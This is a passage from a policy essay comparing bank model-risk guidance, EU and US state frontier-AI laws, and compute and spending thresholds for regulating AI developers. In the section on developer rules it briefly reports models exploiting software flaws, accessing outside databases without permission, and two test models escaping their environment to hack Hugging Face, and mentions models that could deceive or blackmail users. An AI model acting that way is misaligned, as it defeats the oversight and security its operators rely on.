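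- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, and a boss senior enough to make others act on their findings.

The agencies suggested judging validators' influence partly by whether the bank had changed its models, or how it used them, because of what the validators found. This is a better test than looking at an organisation chart, and it is harder to fake.

Validation had three parts and continued after the model went into use. Validators first examined the model's design and the evidence for it. For the loan scorer, they might ask why it uses length of employment and whether the past borrowers in its data resemble the bank's current applicants. They then monitored the model in use, checking the data and code and comparing its results with a benchmark such as data from credit bureaus. Finally, they compared its predictions with what happened.

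Monitoring covered overrides, the cases in which a loan officer goes against the score. If overrides were frequent, or regularly led to better results than the model, the model probably needed revision. Overrides also give the validator some evidence about wrongful refusals, because when an officer lends to someone the model would have refused, the bank finds out whether that person repays. These borrowers are not a fair sample, since officers choose them for a reason.

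Each bank was also supposed to keep an inventory of all its models, recording what each was for, any limits on its use, who was responsible for it and when validators had last examined it. One reason was that models can fail together. If the loan scorer and the model that sets the bank's capital rely on the same unemployment forecast, an overly optimistic forecast will lead the bank to make too many risky loans and hold too little capital to cover the losses.

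The board of directors had ultimate responsibility. Directors, or people they chose, approved the bank's policies on models and reviewed them every year, while senior managers ran the system. Internal auditors checked that models were being validated and that validators had the right incentives, but did not repeat the validators' work.

### Back-testing the loan scorer

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with later results, over a period that the developers did not use to build it. Suppose a bank grants 10,000 loans, and its scoring model predicts that 2 per cent of the borrowers, or 200, will default within a year. At the end of the year, the bank counts 300 defaults.

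The validator first asks how far the count might stray from 200 by luck. If each loan has a 2 per cent chance of default and the loans are independent of one another, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

If the model is correct, the number of defaults would then fall between 173 and 227 in about 95 years out of 100. (Real borrowers differ in risk, which makes the spread slightly smaller.) A count of 300 is about seven standard deviations above the expected number, and the chance of so many defaults is well below one in a billion.

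The calculation assumed that the 2 per cent was right and that the loans were independent. The result shows that at least one of those assumptions is false, but not which one, so the scorer may still be right. Independence is clearly the more doubtful assumption. When a large local employer closes, many borrowers lose their income at once, and a recession does the same on a larger scale.

Suppose two years in three are good, with 1.5 per cent of borrowers defaulting, and one year in three is bad, with 3 per cent defaulting. The average is 2 per cent, so the scorer is right over the long run. In a bad year, the bank should expect 300 defaults.

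The correlation between loans does not have to be large to matter. If any two loans have a correlation of ρ in whether they default, the standard deviation for n loans with default probability p becomes

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]).

With 10,000 loans, even a tiny ρ gets multiplied by nearly 10,000:

| Correlation (ρ) | If one borrower defaults, chance that another given borrower does | Standard deviation | How far 300 is above 200 |
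|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 14 | 7.1 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 46 | 2.2 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 141 | 0.7 standard deviations |

In the bottom row, 300 defaults is unremarkable. The validator then learns about as much about the long-run default rate from the 10,000 loans as from 99 independent loans, and making more loans in the same year would barely help. The validator needs loans from more years, or at least from places whose economies move separately.

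A bank could easily abuse this argument, since it can explain away any bad forecast by assuming a high enough correlation. The validator should therefore estimate the correlation from earlier years instead of picking a figure after seeing the result. A recession is a fair explanation if the 2 per cent was an average over good and bad years, but it explains much less if the scorer used current unemployment figures to predict 2 per cent for this particular year, because the model was supposed to take the recession into account.

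Statistics alone won't show what caused the discrepancy, so the validator investigates. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to find out whether a discrepancy came from something missing in the model, a mistake in how it combined its inputs, or chance. The validator would probably start by checking the data and code, in case someone had entered monthly incomes as yearly ones. The most useful next step is to see which groups of borrowers account for the extra 100 defaults.

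Suppose defaults rose by about half in every score band, and other lenders saw a similar rise. The scorer still ranks applicants correctly but underestimates everyone's risk. The bank can recalibrate it by raising the predicted default rates without changing the ranking. Suppose instead that most of the extra defaults came from customers of a price comparison website the bank had just started using. The scorer was built without data on such customers, so the bank should stop using it for them and build a version that covers them.

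In the meantime, the bank can raise its predictions by hand, tighten the cut-off or send more cases to loan officers. Under the 2011 guidance, an independent reviewer checks the recalibrated model, and the bank tests the old and new versions against actual results. If the new version does no better, it needs more work, perhaps a complete redesign. The agencies called for redevelopment when results fell "consistently" outside the acceptable range, so one bad year doesn't automatically require a rebuild.

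### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and leaves more to each bank. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November framework for examiners, deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The main differences are these:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general, including those that rest on expert judgement | Only complex methods with statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
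| Review | At least once a year for every model | No set interval |
| Validators | Generally separate from developers and users | Independent enough to be objective, with no particular structure |
| Bought models | Vendor supplies evidence and test results, and the bank plans for losing the vendor | Bank understands and monitors the model, with no mention of a backup plan |
| Board | Approves policies and reviews them yearly | No specific tasks |

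The new definition leaves out simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. The loan scorer is still a model. A checklist that gives applicants points for a steady job and a clean record probably isn't, though it could have counted in 2011 because it turned judgement into a number. The agencies warned in 2011 that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. A bank can still make a costly mistake in a spreadsheet, but it would now deal with that under its ordinary controls.

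Two of the changes to the guidance are smaller than they look. Sullivan & Cromwell describe the old guidance as requiring banks to review or validate each model at least annually. The yearly task was only a review, which could confirm that earlier validation was still good enough. Banks were to carry out full validation at "some fixed interval", which each bank could choose.

The other is the provision that lets a bank use a model before anyone has validated it. The Federal Reserve now gives urgent business need as an example of when this may be necessary, provided that the bank tells the people involved about the model's limits and considers controls such as restricting its use. The 2011 guidance already allowed early use with extra controls when, for example, the bank had too little data for validation. Urgency is easier to claim than missing data, because a bank can nearly always find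 a business reason to hurry.

The biggest addition is a method for deciding how much attention to give each model. The bank first considers the model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, the number of assumptions it makes and the quality of its data. A scoring model that combines thousands of variables has more inherent risk than one that uses ten. The bank then considers materiality, which is higher for models used for purposes such as managing financial risk or meeting a regulatory requirement. For an immaterial model, such as one that predicts which customers will open a marketing email, the bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important.

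Materiality here means importance to the bank. Suppose a large bank tries out a credit scorer on a loan product with 200 applicants. The bank could reasonably call the scorer immaterial, even if some of those people lose a home because they are refused a loan. Under the EU AI Act, the same scorer would be high-risk however few people it assessed.

The agencies also now define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition was a little wider and included damage to the bank's reputation, but the Federal Reserve stopped considering reputational risk in its examinations in June 2025. Neither definition is mainly about harm to customers. A scoring model that wrongly rejects applicants is a model risk only to the extent that it costs the bank money, though American laws against discrimination in lending still apply to the bank.

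The guidance may still be relevant to banks below the $30 billion figure if they have many complex models. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the figure matches the OCC's upper limit for a community bank. The 2011 guidance had no minimum bank size when the Federal Reserve and OCC issued it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency behind the new version, set a $1 billion minimum when it adopted the guidance in 2017, with an exception for smaller banks that relied heavily on models.

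Bought models are harder to manage because a vendor may refuse to show the bank its code or data. The agencies accept this, but they still expect someone, inside or outside the bank, to validate the product. A bank that can't see how its loan scorer works can still change one input at a time to see how the score changes, and back-test the scorer on the bank's own borrowers. The EU places most of the duties on the software company that sells the scorer, while American bank guidance is addressed to the bank and influences the software company only through what its customers demand.

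### How much force the guidance has

Neither version is binding, but the 2011 one often read as if it were. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter to the main document, says that all banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with its "supervisory expectations". Federal Reserve examiners inspect banks regularly and work full time at the largest ones, so banks had good reason to take these expectations seriously.

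The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in its legal opinion *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review new regulations, because it had a "substantial impact" on banks. It said the Federal Reserve should have sent SR 11-7 to Congress before it took effect. The Federal Reserve had told GAO that letters like SR 11-7 were not binding, but GAO said this made no difference to its analysis.

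Accounts of how examiners used SR 11-7 suggest the same. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's memo, cites industry feedback and OCC comments that the guidance was being applied "more prescriptively than intended", especially at small banks. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, goes further, describing examiners using the guidance as a checklist and issuing Matters Requiring Attention, formal findings that a bank must address, over gaps such as missing validation paperwork. The blog is weak evidence, but the agencies did have to clarify the guidance repeatedly. In 2021 they issued a statement on models that detect money laundering, which Davis Polk, in *U.S. federal banking agencies issue statement and RFI on model risk management*, interprets as a response to bankers' complaints about the burden. In 2025 the OCC told community banks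 that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

The 2026 text is blunter. In the main text, the agencies promise not to criticise departures from the guidance. A footnote makes an exception for unlawful or unsafe practices and refers to the agencies' existing regulations on the role of guidance, so the formal law has changed less than the tone. In practice, though, examiners no longer have a detailed text that they can hold a bank to.

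On a favourable reading, banks can now focus on the models that matter most. The OCC (2026) presents the change as part of its work to "reduce unnecessary burden" and base examinations on risk. Sullivan & Cromwell expect more flexibility and lower compliance costs. The argument has some merit, since a validator who spends a month confirming that the marketing model still works can't spend that time on the model that scores loans.

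Critics think the agencies have removed too much. The Compliance Podcast Network contrasts 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance with the new 12 and complains that banks now get little direction. The cut is smaller when compared with SR 11-7, which ran to 21 pages. The podcast's hosts expect compliance staff and internal auditors to have less leverage over managers. They also see a risk that enforcement will become more arbitrary, because examiners have fewer written standards and regulators have fewer staff. Some of the criticism is about supervision more generally. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

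The critics' best point is about leverage. The agencies still want validators to have the standing and influence to get models changed, but some of that influence used to come from bank examiners. A validator who wanted to hold back a profitable model could warn managers that an examiner would criticize the bank for using it. That warning, which is now less persuasive, was one answer to Coglianese and Crum's worry about firms that treat required processes as a formality.

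Suppose the bank never back-tests its loan scorer. In 2015 an examiner could have pointed to SR 11-7 and asked why. Today the examiner would have to argue that skipping the test was unsafe at this particular bank. That is fairly easy after 300 borrowers have defaulted but much harder in a year when only 200 do, even though the bank has been just as careless and a warning would do more good.

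## The case for rules on the developers of general-purpose models

A bank that builds its own loan-scoring model can inspect the data and rebuild the model if it performs badly in a back-test. If the bank instead buys a product based on a large language model, it can do neither, and usually the product's vendor can't either. Only the company that trained the language model can retrain it. Supporters of a third kind of AI rule would therefore put process duties, such as testing, documentation and incident reporting, on that company.

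One argument for rules on developers is that a model can be dangerous before any customer has chosen a use for it. A model that can find unknown flaws in software, for example, has that ability by the end of training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, reports that models have exploited such flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026).

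Developers are also better placed than users to correct a model's faults. A user can't easily tell whether a model has learned to deceive, and can't train it to stop. A law on uses might also reach every business that uses AI, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan reject use triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the fullest version of the argument. They are concerned about new risks from the most capable systems, such as deception, large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. They argue that regulating a model's users makes little sense if the model might blackmail or defraud them.

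Supporters of rules on developers also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses in advance, because people will find unexpected uses for a model that can do many things. The EU was slow to ban nudification apps even though that harm was easy to describe, which supports their view.

Their example of the burden is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs or services. Its definition of a decision included small choices made on the way to a final one. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a language model.

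Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies that adopt AI under such duties to leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies bring most of their economic benefit by spreading widely, and that central control tends to slow this spread.

This is a good argument against HB 1709, but much of it concerns how the bill is drafted. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks would probably spare an employer who drafts a job description. Targeted job advertising is a harder case because Annex III lists it as a high-risk use, though most of the duties would then fall on the provider of the advertising system. Better definitions can make a use-based law much less burdensome, but they don't address a danger that arises in training.

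### Why they reject compute triggers

The obvious alternative is to regulate a model because of its own properties. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic multiplications and additions that a computer performs. (A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.)

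Engineers estimate the computation in the first stage of training, called pretraining, with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is a little under three-quarters of the SB 1047 threshold. Doubling the text would take the model over the line.

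No research shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, supporters of SB 1047 picked the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to rough proxies, which the law uses all the time, but they think this one is getting worse.

Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in autumn 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason before it answers. It did much better than its rivals at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at both, and almost certainly took much less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both models improve when they have longer to think about a question. That computation happens after training, so a threshold based on training computation doesn't include it. Google and the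 Chinese company DeepSeek soon adopted the same approach.

Computation is also harder to count than the formula suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several cases:

- A developer uses one model to write practice material for another. Does the computation spent on writing it count?
- A training run fails, and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. Does the lost work count twice?
- A model keeps learning after release. Does everything it does for customers then count as training?
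- A model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that stays below it. Should the law cover the successor?

A legislature could answer any of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, which would leave the same model regulated in one state and unregulated in another.

Critics also complain that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models grow past it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes this point about SB 53, the law that California passed the year after the veto. A threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time if it includes large, unremarkable models but misses small, capable ones.

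Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against regulating models based on their dangerous abilities instead of the computation used to train them, because researchers don't agree on which abilities are dangerous or how to measure them, especially during training. A company that came under the law only when it discovered a dangerous ability would also have a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on these companies to look.

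Some risks don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a developer's security, or a foreign government might steal a valuable training method. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. It might also own two models that could each be fairly harmless alone but dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

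### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research towards AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest a legislature could count only spending on computation.

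Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug maker's conduct doesn't usually make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs one at a time. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by managing itself badly, so much of financial law applies to the institution. Hackers keep inventing ways around an AI model's safeguards, and the developer has to keep responding for as long as people use the model.

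A company trigger also avoids the tedious question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so if every release required a report, someone would have to decide which of these changes were releases. Under a company trigger, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling. It could report separately before any especially risky decision.

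The $1 billion figure has practical advantages over 10²⁶, though it is no better as a measure of danger. A legislator with no technical training can understand it, and the list of companies that spend that much on AI research changes slowly. But somebody has to decide which salaries and computers count as research on broadly capable AI, and a company that also runs a search engine could attribute some of that spending to search. Ball and Ramakrishnan do discuss companies that split their spending between subsidiaries, and think courts could deal with that using existing rules on common control.

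They also describe a hybrid in which a single model above a threshold brings the whole company under the law, and the company's duties then cover all its risky activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step. American states have since passed similar laws, with one important difference.

### What the other side says

Supporters of application-based rules correctly point out that rules on developers would not help a person whose bank wrongly refuses them a loan, but Ball and Ramakrishnan never meant their proposal to cover narrow systems.

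Perault's demand for evidence of risk is a more serious objection. In 2025 the evidence for the worst risks from frontier models came mostly from experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they were very uncertain about the size of those risks, and argued that the law should help to settle the question by making developers disclose what they know. Ziosi gives a similar justification for SB 53. California began by collecting information because acting early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed.

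Regulating to find out whether to regulate is a bit circular. It's reasonable when the duty is easy to meet, as with disclosure, but much less so when the duty is to obtain a licence. The break-ins of 2026 have also made Perault's test easier to pass, at least for cyberattacks.

Ng's comparison with electric motors is about liability, so it is a weaker objection to these laws than it first appears. A duty to publish a safety plan and report accidents doesn't make a developer liable for what other people build with its model.

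Smaller developers are a harder problem for the third camp. If the ability to help make a biological weapon spreads to models well behind the frontier, a law on the biggest spenders would miss many of the companies whose models have it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. A second company-based law might work if only a manageable number of firms had such models. Strict controls on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and they still want rules for the frontier because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

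Open-weight models make the problem worse. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, change it or train away its refusals. A law can still require tests before publication, but afterwards the developer can't monitor how people use the copies or recall them. Continuing duties like those of a bank therefore mostly stop working.

Other critics make the opposite objection, that rules on developers catch too many small companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made this complaint about a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

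### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models uses model triggers at two levels. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and a model above the threshold can fall outside the definition if it is good at only one narrow task.

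The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model. For example, a software company that turns a language model into a loan scorer needs to know the model's limits before it can meet the high-risk requirements for the scorer. Providers that publish their models under a free and open licence don't have to write the technical documentation or give information to these companies, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

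Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after it crosses the line, or learns that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can also put a model below the line into the group because of its abilities or its number of users. Open-weight models get no exemption here. The provider must:

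- evaluate the model, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

These duties are general, and the details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework that sets out which levels of risk it will accept, and to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before releasing a model, it sends the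 Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

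The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Legislators added these duties to the Act last, but the duties are in force well before the high-risk rules that the Act was originally about.

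### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets one threshold for models and another for companies. Under the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

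Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to National Law Review, this means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

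California's revenue threshold would miss some companies that the spending threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover. A new laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors, spend half of it on training and sell nothing. It would exceed their $1 billion threshold, but with no revenue it would not be a large frontier developer in California.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. To meet opponents' concerns, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

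New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first of the three laws to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California had dropped a similar requirement.

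| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | A model that can do a wide range of tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applied August 2025, enforceable August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | A model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the Commission designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | As above |
| California, SB 53 | A developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published framework | January 2026 |
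| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Close to California's, with the same revenue line | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine considers them harmonised enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits. A developer can probably satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each duty, so "patchwork" seems a little strong for now.

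The reports may also be useful to companies that have no duties under these laws. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises businesses to read them before buying AI products. A bank choosing a language model for its loan scorer could read them too, although it won't learn much about credit from a report on catastrophic risk.

### Do Anthropic's models fall below the line?

In December 2026, Anthropic gave critics of compute thresholds their best evidence so far. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that were ahead of every other model when they came out, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many of the models used "considerably less", according to a passage that the forum user backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's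 Shortform*.

It would be easy to conclude that these models escape regulation. That depends on which law applies and how it counts.

Most of them probably don't escape the EU's rules, because the threshold there is ten times lower than California's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. The EU also counts computation broadly: the Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which answers the first of Ball and Ramakrishnan's puzzles.

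California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that the company's figures include later training too. If they had covered only pretraining, the true totals might have been well over the threshold. So on the natural reading, most of the 2026 models are not frontier models in California.

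Some doubt remains, because the statute adds up the operations used on successive versions. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's original training and another 1 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total of 8 × 10²⁵ is under the 10²⁶ threshold. If the developer spends 3 × 10²⁵ on an upgrade six months later, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model. Anthropic's statement does not make clear whether the company added up its upgrades in this way. The statute also does not mention synthetic data, so a model could be over 10²⁶ by the EU's method and under it by California's.

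A developer can also distill a large model, which means training a small model on its outputs. The small model gains some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. It is arguably a new model rather than a modification of the old one, in which case California's law doesn't count the computation used to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation cost more than $5 million.

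Anthropic itself almost certainly remains subject to SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold, and "most" implies that a few of Anthropic's were. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that these include its largest models, Mythos and Fable.

Covering the company helps less than one might hope, however, because most of SB 53's duties are still attached to individual models. A large developer's framework applies to its frontier models, its transparency report is due when it releases a frontier model, and the definition of a critical safety incident is also tied to frontier models. If a new Claude model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, Anthropic could legally release it in California without the report, even if it was the most capable model on sale. California borrowed the kind of trigger used in Ball and Ramakrishnan's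 hybrid, but the hybrid would have avoided this gap because it extends the company's duties to all its risky activities.

A company that kept all its models below 10²⁶ operations would be outside SB 53, whatever its revenue. Staying below that threshold will get easier as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that improvements that became available in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third. If so, a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations under the old methods now needs about 10²⁶, which is the threshold. These are an outsider's estimates, but given what Kaplan has disclosed, it is hard to dispute that the computation needed is falling.

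### Other ways to measure a model

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower loss means a better model. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect improvements in pretraining methods.

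Like the formula for pretraining, loss leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the evaluation settings varied, so small differences mean little, but these problems are less likely to explain a gap of twelve points between two models from the same company.

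Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Relying on tests again raises the problem that a company may prefer not to look for risks. To address this, Anthropic proposes giving independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal work, which would help if the evaluators could choose their own tests.

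A legislature may do best to keep compute as a first filter but not as the only test. The EU does this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold without a new law. California has less flexibility because only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to update them, with the first report due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* broadly approves of SB 53 but says the law's value depends on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

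### Proposals to change the rules

California may rewrite SB 53 before New York's and Illinois's laws have had much effect. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked the state in August 2026 to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin notes that the Hugging Face break-in triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules. In November, the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

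Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reviews and endorses two of several bills that legislators introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 is far more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and require a waiting period before developers use a new model to build the next one. It would also let the state slow or cap improvements in capability. These rules would no longer let a company design its own process, and justifying them requires much stronger evidence of danger than justifying a published framework.

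Congress has not passed such a law. In October 2026 Sacks said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating there, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That threshold looks far too low next to the figure of about 10²⁷ operations for leading models in EconoTimes's account of the dispute. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models really took less than 10²⁶, the gap is much smaller, and a threshold at the states' level would miss many of the models the bill is meant to cover. Sacks's worry about small companies would remain, but a revenue or spending test could address most of it.

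## Whether uses can be sorted into tiers reliably

If a law applies above 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue, developers can argue about how to count, but they know what they are counting. The EU's high-risk tier instead depends on phrases such as "safety component" and "creditworthiness", and it works only if people acting in good faith put the same system in the same tier. Otherwise, two companies that sell nearly identical products could have very different duties.

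*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that many of the Act's criteria are abstract, so the provider or deployer has to assess the actual risk of a particular system. This leaves plenty of room for disagreement about which tier a system belongs in.

### Two counts of high-risk systems

While the Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tried sorting 106 real examples from a public library for *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The examples covered ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and accounting. For each one, appliedAI asked whether it was an AI system, whether the draft covered it, whether the draft banned it and, if it wasn't banned, whether it was high-risk.

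| Tier | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore range from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

Some business functions were much easier to sort than others. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. One open question was whether a company legally required to look for fraud or money laundering is acting on behalf of the police.

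These figures are a poor guide to current law, because legislators later changed much of Annex III and wrote the exemption in Article 6(3). Even in 2023, 58 per cent was probably far too high. appliedAI reported that the EU institutions it consulted would have put most of the unclear cases in the lower tier. Its study also recorded only one group's doubts, so it can't show whether a second group would have sorted the other 64 systems the same way.

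The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a related non-profit, later tried again with the final text. For *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, it sorted 628 German AI startups in four steps:

1. A language model searched the web for what each startup sold, and found 2,451 uses in all.
2. Five language models from different companies classified each use, and the majority decided. If the vote was tied, the lower tier won.
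3. Two human reviewers checked the results, and discussed any that either of them doubted.
4. The institute gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use.

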